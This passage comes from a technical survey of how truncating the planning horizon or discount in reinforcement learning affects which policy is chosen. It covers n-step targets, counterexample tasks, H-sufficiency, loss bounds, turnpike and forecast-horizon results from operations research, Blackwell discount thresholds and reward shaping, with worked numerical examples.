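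### Comparison with n-step targets

The biases of chunked critics and uncorrected $n$-step targets have different causes. The $n$-step bias comes from poor actions in the data, and the chunked bias from actions that reacted to chance events. To compare them, Li, Park and Levine define the data as $\delta$-suboptimal if, for every state and action that they contain,

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n V^*(s_{t+n})\big] \ge \delta$$

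where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the values under optimal behaviour. The left side is the loss from following the data policy for the $n-1$ intermediate steps, the same quantity that came to 8 for action $a$ in the example. If $n$ equals the chunk length, the data are strongly $\varepsilon$-consistent and $\delta$ exceeds $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, then the value of the chunked policy is higher than the value of the $n$-step policy.

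The theorem requires a gap at every recorded state and action, so a single action after which the data policy behaves optimally, or after which the episode ends, makes $\delta$ zero. This happens in the running example, where the gap is 8 for $a$ but 0 for $b$. The theorem therefore cannot establish a strict advantage for the chunked critic there, even though that critic chooses correctly and the two-step learner does not. Real datasets that contain some complete, well-executed episodes may easily fail the requirement in the same way.

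A more serious limitation is that "value" in the result means different things for the two policies. For the chunked policy it is the return the agent would actually earn, while for the $n$-step policy it is the learner's own estimate, which the data policy's mistakes bias downward. Suppose the reward for $b$ were 1 instead of 4. The two-step learner would still estimate $a$ at 2, but it would now choose $a$. At $s_1$ it would take the good action, whose value of 10 it has learned correctly because no recorded actions follow it. It would earn 10, the same as the chunked policy, even though its estimate for $a$ is 8 too low.

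Li, Park and Levine acknowledge that the estimate may be below the actual value, and they prove a separate result about actual returns. For any $n$ above 1, they construct a task in which the chunked policy is optimal and the $n$-step policy earns less by almost $\delta'/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta'$ is an upper limit on the gap at every recorded state and action. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a gap of at most 0.03, the shortfall can approach 3 out of 100. The construction does not establish how common such tasks are.

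## Decision problems in which truncation selects the wrong policy

Nidadala and Guthi construct three small deterministic tasks in which shortening the horizon leads a learner to the wrong policy or leaves it unable to identify the right one. In the delayed-penalty task, collecting small rewards triggers a large penalty that falls beyond the shortened horizon. In the commitment task, the first action decides the outcome, but the learner sees only the steps that follow, which are the same whichever action was taken. In the merged-branches task, two actions lead to different states that the learner represents as the same state. Nidadala and Guthi argue that infinite data and perfect function approximation would not fix these failures. That is true of the learners they define, but many practical methods differ from those learners in ways that affect this conclusion.

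### A penalty that arrives after the cut

In the delayed-penalty task, the agent passes through states $s_0$ to $s_H$ and chooses in each between a greedy action, which gives a reward of 1, and a patient action, which gives 0. Both actions lead to the next state, but taking the greedy action even once sets a flag. If the flag is set at $s_{H+1}$, the episode ends with a penalty $M$ larger than $H+1$; otherwise it ends with a reward of 0. The truncated objective sums only the first $H+1$ rewards, so it excludes the penalty.

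With $H=3$ and $M=10$, the agent makes four choices. Four greedy actions earn 4 inside the window but −6 in total, while four patient actions earn 0 either way. The truncated objective therefore selects the greedy policy. The loss can be arbitrarily large because $M$ has no upper limit.

Replanning at every step, so that the window moves forward, doesn't help here because the first greedy action has already set the flag. At $s_1$ the penalty enters the window, and the agent correctly values three more greedy actions at 3 − 10 = −7 and patience at −10. It stays greedy, which by then is the right choice. Extending the first window by one reward would have prevented the mistake.

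In other tasks, replanning at each step lowers the return. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a reward once, at a time of its choosing. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to wait once and collect 2/3. At the second step, it can get 3/4 by waiting once more, so it waits again. The same happens at every later step, so the agent earns nothing, although its original plan would have earned 2/3.

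An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait twice, collect 3/4 and never change its plan. But a discount factor can still be too low. In the delayed-penalty task, any factor below about 0.71 gives the greedy policy a higher value than the patient one. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the general point that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

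### Adding a value estimate at the cut

The delayed-penalty result applies directly to agents trained on purely truncated returns, such as the one Amiranashvili and colleagues built. De Asis and colleagues acknowledge that control may be suboptimal when the final horizon is short. Nidadala and Guthi also connect the delayed-penalty result to the scaling work of Park and colleagues, whose $n$-step targets, unlike purely truncated returns, include an estimate of the tail.

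That estimate changes which action the learner chooses. Suppose half of the recorded episodes are greedy throughout, the other half are patient throughout, and the state includes the flag. An accurate value for $s_4$ is then −10 with the flag set and 0 without it. The four-step target at $s_0$ is 4 − 10 = −6 for the greedy action and 0 + 0 = 0 for the patient one, so the learner chooses the patient action.

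If the state omits the flag, the network must give $s_4$ a single value. The best single value is the average, −5, which makes the targets −1 for the greedy action and −5 for the other, so truncation still selects the greedy action. A different mix of episodes would not change this, because the estimate adds the same amount to both targets and the greedy action stays ahead by 4.

Even with the flag in the state, the data policy can bring the mistake back. Nidadala and Guthi assume that this policy heavily favours the greedy action. If it chooses greedily 90% of the time, independently at each step, an episode that starts with a patient action almost always contains a greedy one later, and so ends in the penalty. The uncorrected four-step target then averages 2.7 − 9.99 = −7.29 for the patient action and 3.7 − 10 = −6.3 for the greedy one, so the greedy action wrongly ranks higher.

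| Target at $s_0$ | Data | Greedy action | Patient action | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely truncated, four rewards | Half greedy, half patient episodes | 4 | 0 | Greedy |
| Four-step, flag in the state | Half greedy, half patient episodes | −6 | 0 | Patient |
| Four-step, flag hidden | Half greedy, half patient episodes | −1 | −5 | Greedy |
| Full return | Half greedy, half patient episodes | −6 | 0 | Patient |
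| Four-step, flag in the state | 90% greedy at each step | −6.3 | −7.29 | Greedy |

Off-policy bias causes the mistake in the last row. The target includes the penalty, but it counts the data policy's later greedy actions against the patient action. The patient action would rank first if the data policy chose greedily less than about 54% of the time. It would also rank first with one-step targets, which avoid this bias, given enough data. Park and colleagues concede that methods based on $n$-step returns implicitly assume near-optimal behaviour within short segments of the data, and this dataset violates that assumption. The example is therefore a warning about $n$-step methods, but the problem is the quality of the recorded actions rather than a missing tail.

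### Windows that begin after the decisive action

The commitment task gives no reward until the end. At $s_0$ the agent chooses $L$ or $R$, and both lead to $s_1$. It then moves along a chain of states with one available action each. At the end it receives 1 if it chose $L$ and 0 if it chose $R$. The state must record the choice for this to be a Markov decision process, but Nidadala and Guthi hide that record from the learner. They also start every window at $s_1$, so all windows are identical, and no algorithm that uses only these windows can be sure to choose $L$.

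The conclusion is correct, mainly because the later states do not record which action the agent took at $s_0$, and less because the window is short. A window from $s_1$ to the end of the episode would show whether the agent earned 1 or 0, but not whether it had chosen $L$ or $R$. If the states recorded the choice and the windows covered the whole episode, even one-step targets would work, because they would carry the final 1 back along the states that follow $L$ and the 0 back along those that follow $R$.

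A short horizon destroys information when the windows cover the whole episode but the state does not record the choice. With $H=3$, no window contains both the first action and the final reward. The bootstrapped value at the end of the first window averages over episodes that began with $L$ and those that began with $R$, so both actions get the same target.

Nidadala and Guthi describe windows that exclude the first action as standard in offline training, but neither of the two transformer-based methods they cite fits that description. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) train a network to predict the recorded action from the last $K$ steps of states, actions and returns-to-go. A return-to-go is the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, however short the window is. To get good actions, they give the network a high return-to-go, and it predicts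 the action that went with it. They sample windows from whole trajectories, and no rule excludes the first action. In the commitment task, a single-step window would be enough for the network to choose $L$, because a return-to-go of 1 at $s_0$ always accompanies $L$.

Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on a task in which the reward depends on a much earlier action. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and then reaches a room with a door, which gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts, while conservative Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, succeeded in 13.3%. Decision Transformer had the entire episode as context, so the experiment shows that it can link a distant reward to an early action but does not test short context windows.

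The other method searches for action sequences with high predicted reward. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, warn that this can lead to "myopic behavior". They therefore also train their model to predict the return-to-go, and rank each candidate sequence by its predicted rewards plus the estimated return after it ends. This estimate reflects the policy that collected the data, so it can understate a better policy's return. Janner and colleagues found it adequate in many environments, but better value functions helped in the hardest ones, such as those with sparse rewards.

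### States that look alike

The merged-branches task gives each choice its own chain of states. Action $L$ leads through $u_1, \dots, u_{H+1}$ to a reward of 1, and $R$ leads through $v_1, \dots, v_{H+1}$ to 0. The environment itself hides nothing, but the learner's representation maps $u_t$ and $v_t$ to the same features for every $t$ up to $H$. The windows again begin after the first action, and they end before the chains become distinguishable. (By Nidadala and Guthi's own definition, a window of length $H$ that starts at $u_1$ would include $u_{H+1}$, so the example needs windows one state shorter.)

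Even if windows can begin anywhere, the merged features still limit which targets work. Let $H=3$, and let half of the episodes begin with each action. A target of one, two or three steps from $s_0$ bootstraps from a merged state, whose average value is 0.5, so the target is 0.5 for both actions. A four-step target bootstraps from $u_4$ or $v_4$ and gives the correct values, 1 and 0. In this example, a longer target corrects an error that better training of the value network could not correct unless the representation also changed.

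Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turn this effect into a test for missing state information. They estimate a policy's value with two settings of $\lambda$ and compare the results. In a Markov decision process the difference is always zero, because every $\lambda$-return has the same fixed point. They prove that it is almost always nonzero in a broad class of problems where the agent sees only part of the state. In the merged-branches task, the estimated value of $L$ is 0.5 with $\lambda=0$ and 1 with $\lambda=1$, so the test detects the missing information. The test needs returns that extend past the merged states, so it would not work on windows cropped as Nidadala and Guthi propose.

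Full returns have another advantage when a learner cannot tell some states apart. Pendrith and McGarity show in *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains* that, for a general class of such problems, learning from undiscounted full returns keeps the best observation-based policies as equilibria, so a learner already following one has no incentive to change it. Discounting or temporal-difference learning removes this guarantee.

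### H-sufficiency

Nidadala and Guthi propose a single property, H-sufficiency, to explain all three failures. Let $J(\pi)$ be the full expected return of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. A task and its dataset $D$ are H-sufficient if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\tau_{t:t+H}\mid\pi)=\mathcal{L}_D(\tau_{t:t+H}\mid\pi^*)\ \text{ for all } t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\pi)=J(\pi^*)$$

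Here $\mathcal{L}_D(\tau_{t:t+H}\mid\pi)$ is the distribution of length-$H$ segments that the learner may use. The condition requires that any policy that produces the same segments as the best policy also earn the same return. The commitment and merged-branches tasks violate this condition because $L$ and $R$ produce the same segments but earn 1 and 0, respectively.

Nidadala and Guthi write that H-sufficiency fails in the delayed-penalty task too, but by their formal definition it holds. The best policy always acts patiently, so its segments contain only zeros before the end of the episode. Any policy that sometimes acts greedily produces some segments with a reward of 1, so only the best policy matches the best policy's segments. H-sufficiency would hold even if the learner could see only the total reward in the first window, which is 0 for the patient policy and positive for every other.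 The learner can distinguish the policies but still selects the wrong one because it ranks a truncated return of 4 above the patient policy's 0.

The same problem affects their list of conditions for safe horizon reduction, of which they say at least one must hold:

- H-identifiability: policies with different full returns produce distinguishable segments.
- Objective consistency: truncated returns rank policies in the same order as full returns.
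- Dataset and representation sufficiency: the data and the state representation preserve every distinction that matters for the decision within the shortened horizon.

Nidadala and Guthi call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and the delayed-penalty task shows why. If the state includes the flag and windows can start anywhere, the task satisfies H-identifiability, yet truncation selects the wrong policy. A learner that maximises truncated returns needs both a truncated objective that favours the right policy and enough data to estimate that objective.

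H-sufficiency also doesn't account for one way of losing information. Suppose that the learner sees only windows that start at $s_0$ and stop after four rewards. A version of the task with a penalty of 10 and a version with no penalty would produce identical windows, although patience is best in one and greed in the other. No learner could be right in both. Both versions are still H-sufficient, because H-sufficiency compares policies within one task, whereas this learner cannot tell which task it faces. If it can also use windows that start later, some of them contain the penalty, and the data are enough to find the right answer. The only remaining problem is then the truncated objective, which can be fixed without new data by replacing the zero at the cut with an accurate value.

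### Telling policies apart and ranking them

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In the delayed-penalty task, switching from the patient policy to the greedy one raises the truncated return from 0 to 4 and lowers the full return from 0 to −6, so the pair is hackable. In the commitment and merged-branches tasks, every policy earns zero inside the window, so the truncated return gives the learner no guidance but never favours a worse policy over a better one.

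How badly the truncated objective misorders policies depends on the size of the penalty it omits. With $H=3$ and a penalty below 1, the truncated and full returns rank all deterministic policies in the same order. Between 1 and 4, taking four greedy actions is still the best deterministic policy under both returns, but taking only one has a lower full return than patience and a higher truncated return. Above 4, the best deterministic policy under the truncated return is no longer the best under the full return.

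Objective consistency is much harder to satisfy once policies can choose at random. With a penalty of 0.5, a policy that always takes exactly one greedy action earns 1 inside the window and 0.5 in full. Another policy, which takes four greedy actions with probability 0.24 and none otherwise, averages 0.96 inside the window and 0.84 in full. The truncated objective therefore prefers the first policy, while the full objective prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreement is the general case. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them makes all policies equal. Agreement on the best policy alone is a weaker requirement, and some truncated objectives meet it. In this example, always taking four greedy actions is best under both objectives, even when random policies are allowed.

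## Conditions under which a truncated objective keeps the best policy

Truncation keeps two policies in the right order if the rewards it drops differ less between them than the rewards it counts. Let $J(\pi)$ be the full expected return of a policy and $J_H(\pi)$ the expected sum of its first $H$ discounted rewards, and suppose that the two differ by at most $e$ for every policy. If the truncated score of $\pi_1$ is more than $2e$ above that of $\pi_2$, then

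$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\ \ge\ \big(J_H(\pi_1)-e\big)-\big(J_H(\pi_2)+e\big)\ >\ 0$$

and the full return also ranks $\pi_1$ higher. A smaller gap leaves the order open, but the possible loss is still limited. The policy with the best truncated score falls short of the best full return by at most $2e$.

For rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, De Asis and colleagues' bound on the dropped tail makes $e$ about 37 for $H=100$ and 0.66 for $H=500$. Two policies' truncated scores must therefore differ by more than 73 or 1.3, respectively, to guarantee the same ranking under the full return. A 100-step return lies between about −63 and 63, so the required gap is more than half the possible range. With fewer than 69 steps, no pair of policies can meet the condition. Guaranteeing the ranking for a gap of 1 takes 528 steps, and every tenfold reduction in the gap adds about 229 more.

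The threshold $2e$ covers the worst case, in which one policy's tail is as good as possible and the other's is as bad as possible. Only the difference between the tails matters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tails at $H=100$ range from 0 to 37 instead of from −37 to 37, so the required gap halves.

A practitioner can calculate $e$ from the discount factor and a limit on the rewards. The step-limit formula of Kernbach and colleagues is the same calculation in reverse. They can also estimate the gap between two policies by repeatedly running both for $H$ steps. But training mostly compares policies that differ only slightly, and their gap will rarely exceed $2e$. Without discounting, $e$ is unbounded unless something else limits the later rewards, which is why the penalty in the delayed-penalty task could do unlimited damage.

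### Lookahead with an estimated tail

Now replace the zero at the cut with an estimate $\hat V$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value $V^*$ in every state. In $H$-step lookahead, the agent searches for the $H$ actions that maximise the predicted rewards plus $\gamma^H \hat V(s_{t+H})$. The error at the cut enters each plan's score multiplied by $\gamma^H$, so by the argument above the chosen plan is at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. An agent that carries out the whole plan before making a new one can lose this amount once every $H$ steps, which adds up to

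$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma^H+\gamma^{2H}+\dots)=\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) gives a bound with this term for agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. For $H=1$, the term reduces to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, an older result of Singh and Yee.

However, Sikchi and colleagues define their agent as one that takes only the first action of each plan and then plans again, and such an agent can lose more than the formula's limit. Suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=2$ is in a room, where it receives a reward of 0 for leaving or −1.6 for waiting. Leaving takes it to a corridor and then to a yard, where it stays, with no further rewards. All true values are 0, but the estimate is +1 for the corridor and −1 for the yard, so $\varepsilon=1$. Leaving now scores $0.81\cdot(-1)=-0.81$,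 while waiting once and then leaving ends in the corridor and scores $-1.6+0.81=-0.79$. The agent therefore waits, and because it faces the same choice at every step, it never leaves. Its total discounted loss is 16, while the formula's limit is 8.5.

An agent that replans after every action satisfies a weaker bound, $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 16.2 in this example. Planning $H-1$ steps ahead reduces the value error to at most $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$, and applying Singh and Yee's result to the remaining step gives the bound. The table shows how large the difference is at $\gamma=0.99$.

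| $H$ | Largest dropped tail, rewards from −1 to 1 | Largest loss if the agent completes each plan | Largest loss if it replans after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 198ε | 198ε |
| 10 | 90 | 19ε | 181ε |
| 100 | 37 | 1.2ε | 73ε |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.013ε | 1.3ε |

A zero tail is the special case $\hat V=0$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of $V^*$, up to 100 here. Sikchi and colleagues point out that any estimate closer to $V^*$ than zero therefore improves the worst case.

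Longer lookahead adds error if the agent's model of the environment is wrong. Sikchi and colleagues measure the model's error by the total variation distance $\epsilon_m$ between predicted and real next states, and their bound includes terms that accumulate this error over the plan. At $\gamma=0.99$ with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound still allows a loss of about 20 for an error of 0.001 per step, however far ahead the agent looks. They conclude that lookahead helps when the value error is larger than the model error, which they expect when data are scarce.

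The bounds apply to planning, where the agent chooses the best $H$ actions. An uncorrected $n$-step target also has off-policy bias, which the bounds don't cover.

$\varepsilon$ is hard to check in practice because $V^*$ is unknown in a task that still needs solving. A practitioner can compare value estimates with the returns that the current policy earns, but this measures the distance to $V^\pi$, and only in the states visited. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on planning with learned values, quotes a classic bound that uses the distance to $V^\pi$ instead. If an agent repeatedly alternates between estimating its policy's value and improving the policy, its eventual loss is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest remaining estimation error. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 19,800, so for an error of 0.01 the bound is 198, almost the entire range of possible returns.

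### Harmless errors

These bounds assume that errors push every comparison in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with states $s_0$ and $s_1$, action $a$ leads to $s_1$, whose true value is 10, and action $b$ ends the episode with a reward of 4. Any estimate of $s_1$ above 4 leads to the right choice, whether it is 4.1 or 100. If $b$ instead led to a state worth 4, estimates of 40 for $s_1$ and 34 for that state would also lead to the right choice, because both are too high by 30.

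The true gap in this example is 6, so the error must be below 3 to satisfy the $2e$ rule. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner that fails it may still choose correctly in every state. To check whether the estimates rank two actions correctly, a practitioner can try both from the same state and run the episodes to the end. This requires an environment that can be reset to a chosen state and a good policy for the remaining steps.

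### Turnpike theorems

Operations researchers studied truncated objectives long before deep reinforcement learning, mainly to plan production and maintenance. They often use a rolling-horizon procedure, in which they solve a finite version of an infinite-horizon problem, carry out only the first decision, then move the window forward and solve again. The first decision can be optimal for the infinite-horizon problem even when the value of the finite plan is far from the true value.

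Shapiro's *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* (1968) proves that in a finite, discounted problem, an optimal finite-horizon plan starts by following an optimal infinite-horizon policy if the horizon is long enough, and gives an upper limit on the length needed. Near the end, the plan may depart from that policy and give up rewards that fall beyond the horizon. The name "turnpike" comes from the advice to take the motorway for most of a long journey and use local roads only near the end.

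*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof that, with enough steps left, the action that is best under the truncated objective is also optimal under the full one. Let $\Delta$ be the action gap, the smallest difference in any state between the value of the best action and that of an action that is not optimal. Let $V_k$ be the best value attainable with $k$ steps left. As $k$ grows, $V_k$ approaches $V^*$. Once the two differ by less than $\Delta/2$ in every state, each action's score is off by less than $\Delta/2$, so an action that is not optimal cannot score higher than the best one. This applies the $2e$ rule to single actions instead of whole policies.

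With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1 and an action gap of 1, the proof requires 528 steps after the first action. At that horizon or any longer one, an agent that replans at every step always takes an optimal action. The theorem holds for any terminal values, not just zero. If the estimate at the cut is within 5 of the true value, 230 steps are enough.

When several actions tie for best, the finite problem may select only some of them, but Piunovskiy's proof still guarantees that each selected action is optimal. A more serious difficulty is that $\Delta$ is a minimum over all states, and in a large task two actions are likely to be almost equally good in some state, which makes the required horizon very long. With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, there is usually no gap at all because neighbouring actions have nearly the same value. The loss bounds still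 apply in such tasks, but exact agreement is unrealistic. A practitioner can calculate $\Delta$ only for problems small enough to solve exactly.

### Planning and forecast horizons

If demand, prices or costs change over time, a planner also needs to know how much of the future to forecast. Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues distinguish two horizons in *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (2005). At a solution horizon, the first decision of the finite problem matches that of the infinite one. Data beyond a forecast horizon cannot affect whether that first decision is optimal. Even if a solution horizon exists, the planner may need an infinite forecast to confirm it, which the method was supposed to avoid.

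Bean and Smith (1984), in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, study discounted problems with finitely many options at each decision and costs that eventually grow no faster than some exponential. They show that each such problem has a finite-horizon version whose first decision agrees with an infinite-horizon optimum. If the best strategy eventually repeats in a cycle, it is also unique for almost all interest rates, and a planning horizon then exists. Hopp, Bean and Smith (1987), in *A New Optimality Criterion for Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theory to undiscounted problems. They call a strategy optimal, roughly, if the best strategies for longer and longer finite problems approach it along some sequence of horizons, and they give conditions under which such a strategy also has the best discounted or average reward.

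Many of these results require a unique optimum, and Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues write that uniqueness is usually difficult, if not impossible, to establish. They use the sale of an asset to show how a tie can make a problem unsolvable with finite data. For example, suppose that each period the owner receives an offer of 2 with probability 0.5, an offer of 1 with probability 0.25, or no offer. Waiting costs 0.35 per period, and the discount factor is 0.9. An owner with an offer of 1 can accept it or wait, and waiting is worth $-0.35+0.9\cdot1.5=1$, so the two choices tie. If the waiting cost will fall slightly at some future date, waiting becomes strictly better, and if it will rise, accepting becomes strictly better. This is true however distant the date is, so the owner cannot settle the decision with any finite forecast, although a wrong choice loses almost nothing when the date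 is far away.

Operations researchers have also developed tests of whether a proposed horizon is long enough. *A Stopping Rule for Forecasting Horizons in Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Bean, Hopp and Duenyas) uses an integer program to decide whether a given horizon is a forecast horizon, and to bound the error from choosing a particular first action. Hopp's *Identifying forecast horizons in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (1989) gives a formula for a horizon long enough for any chosen tolerance. For planning how much to produce in each period, *Rolling Planning Horizons* shows that the truncation error is at most the value of perfect information about demand beyond the horizon. A manager can therefore treat the horizon as long enough if better forecasts of distant demand would be worth little. These tests rely on known transition probabilities or a simple problem structure,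 and deep reinforcement learning usually has neither.

### Environments that forget

Like discounting, randomness can make the distant future irrelevant to a decision. If random events soon erase an action's effect, the expected later rewards are nearly the same for every action. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* shows that how fast finite-horizon policies approach the optimal one depends on the differences between state values, not on the values themselves.

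Suppose the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs overlap by at least 10%. Then, at each step, the earlier choice has at least a 10% chance of no longer affecting what follows. Differences between values are therefore multiplied by at most $0.9\gamma$ per step, or 0.891 at $\gamma=0.99$. For an action gap of 1, 26 further steps are enough to make the first decision optimal, compared with 528 without the overlap assumption. Alden and Smith's *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* proves an error bound in which this overlap, a Doeblin coefficient, acts much like a discount factor.

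*Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes* (Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre, 1990) gives conditions under which the reward of a rolling-horizon policy approaches the optimum geometrically as the horizon grows, with or without discounting. For average rewards, the condition is the overlap just described. A deterministic environment violates this condition if any two actions lead to different states, because the distributions then do not overlap. The delayed-penalty task also violates it, where one greedy action sets a flag for the rest of the episode.

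Without discounting or overlap, even a very long horizon can select the wrong policy. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.1 per step or enter a cycle that gives rewards of 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The cycle is better, averaging 1 per step. With a horizon of three steps, entering now gives 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, while staying once and then entering gives 0.1 + 0 + 2 = 2.1, so the agent stays, and it stays again each time it replans. The same happens at every odd horizon, including 1,000,001, because waiting one step lets the plan end on a reward of 2. At every even horizon, the agent enters the cycle immediately.

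Della Vecchia, Di Marco and Jean-Marie (2011), in *Illustrated review of convergence conditions of the value iteration algorithm*, identify periodic behaviour as the main obstacle for average rewards and propose a modified rolling-horizon procedure that does not require checking for it. They also prove that the rolling-horizon policy converges if the finite-horizon values converge geometrically after subtracting the steady growth from the average reward. In a similar test from Piunovskiy, sufficiently long plans begin with decisions that maximise the average reward if adding one more step eventually raises the best total reward by the same amount in every state. A practitioner can monitor this increase while solving a small problem. In a large simulator, they could instead start pairs of episodes that differ in one action and measure how long their rewards differ, but a sample could miss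 a rare action with permanent effects.

### The discount factor needed for the best average reward

Lowering the discount factor raises the same problem as a sharp cutoff. If a task has no natural discount factor and the goal is to maximise the average reward per step, $\gamma$ must be close enough to 1 that the discounted optimum also maximises that average. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, also maximises the average reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal.

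The best policy can change several times below the threshold. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a path with rewards of 0, 6 and −8. The path is worth $6\gamma-8\gamma^2$, which exceeds 1 only for $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1/2, so the best choice changes from the immediate reward to the path and back as $\gamma$ rises. A third option, with rewards of 0, 8/3 and −16/9, ties with the immediate reward at exactly $\gamma=3/4$ and is worse everywhere else. Because of this tie, the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, although the immediate reward is optimal from 1/2 onward. Truncation without discounting causes the same reversal, because the path is worse than the immediate reward over one step, better over two and worse over three.

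One can construct tasks in which the optimal policy switches back and forth between two policies any number of times as $\gamma$ increases, with the switches at any chosen discount factors. Raising $\gamma$ until the policy stops changing therefore does not guarantee that it would not change again at a higher $\gamma$.

Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the threshold from the number of states and the precision of the rewards and probabilities. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so two policies have equal value at the roots of a polynomial. That polynomial also has a root at 1, and distinct roots must be at least a certain distance apart, by a result from number theory. Even for three states, rewards of at most 1, and rewards and probabilities that are all multiples of one half, the bound corresponds to a discount horizon of about $10^{27}$ steps.

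Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) obtain the tightest bounds so far in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, but exponential growth in the number of states is unavoidable in the worst case. They cite tasks with random transitions and $n$ states in which the discount horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ must be of the order of $2^{n/3}$, roughly a billion for 90 states. For deterministic tasks in which only the average reward matters, they quote an older result that a discount horizon of $8Wn^3$ is enough, where $W$ is the largest absolute value of the integer rewards. For 100 states and $W=1$, that is 8 million steps.

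The bounds require integer or rational data because arbitrarily small differences in reward can push the required discount factor arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if one action pays 1 now and another pays $1+x$ a step later, the second is better only when $\gamma>1/(1+x)$, and this threshold approaches 1 as $x$ shrinks to 0. For a small task with a complete table of transitions and rewards, a practitioner could calculate the bound, but could also maximise the average reward directly by linear programming. For a task that needs a neural network, the bound does not help in choosing $\gamma$.

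### Reshaping rewards with a heuristic

A shorter horizon becomes safer if the near rewards already contain information about the distant ones. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer picks a function $\Phi$ of the state and replaces each reward with $r'_t = r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$. Over the full return, this shifts all policies' scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Over $H$ steps, most of the added terms cancel:

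$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i r'_{t+i} = G_t^H+\gamma^H\Phi(s_{t+H})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Dropping the tail after reshaping therefore has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and using $\Phi$ as the estimate at the cut.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, use this to improve on imitation learning. They estimate an expert's value function from demonstrations, use the estimate as $\Phi$, and train the agent to optimise the reshaped rewards over $k$ steps. If $\Phi$ equals $V^*$, one step is enough. If $\Phi$ is off by $\varepsilon$, they show that a one-step learner can lose on the order of $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and that using $k$ steps reduces the bound to the order of $\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. They assume that a single fixed policy is best over the next $k$ steps from every state. No such policy exists in the example of the agent that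 keeps waiting in a room, because the best plan there is to wait once and then leave from the same state.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon gradually instead of cutting it. Their heuristic $h$ is a guess at $V^*$ that comes from domain knowledge or earlier data. (A person's approval of an action could serve the same purpose.) The agent solves a modified task with

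$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

At $\lambda=0$ the heuristic replaces the entire future after one step, and at $\lambda=1$ the objective is that of the original task. Setting the heuristic to zero is equivalent to lowering the discount factor. In the $s_0$/$s_1$ example, suppose $h(s_1)=2$, the value under the old data policy. Action $a$ then scores $2(1-\lambda)+10\lambda=2+8\lambda$, so the agent chooses correctly for any $\lambda$ above 0.25.

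Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to $h$ in every state does not change the best policy. The differences between states must still be accurate enough compared with the immediate rewards, so their inference that only the relative ordering of states matters is too strong. For example, a heuristic of 3 for $s_1$ and 0 for the end of the episode has the correct order, but at $\lambda=0$ it makes $a$ score 3, and the agent picks $b$, which scores 4. The constant must also be added to terminal states. Subtracting 7 from the correct values of both $s_1$ and the end gives $a$ a score of 3 and $b$ a score of −3, so the agent still picks $a$. However, most code fixes the terminal value at zero, and subtracting 7 from $s_1$ alone makes the agent pick $b$.

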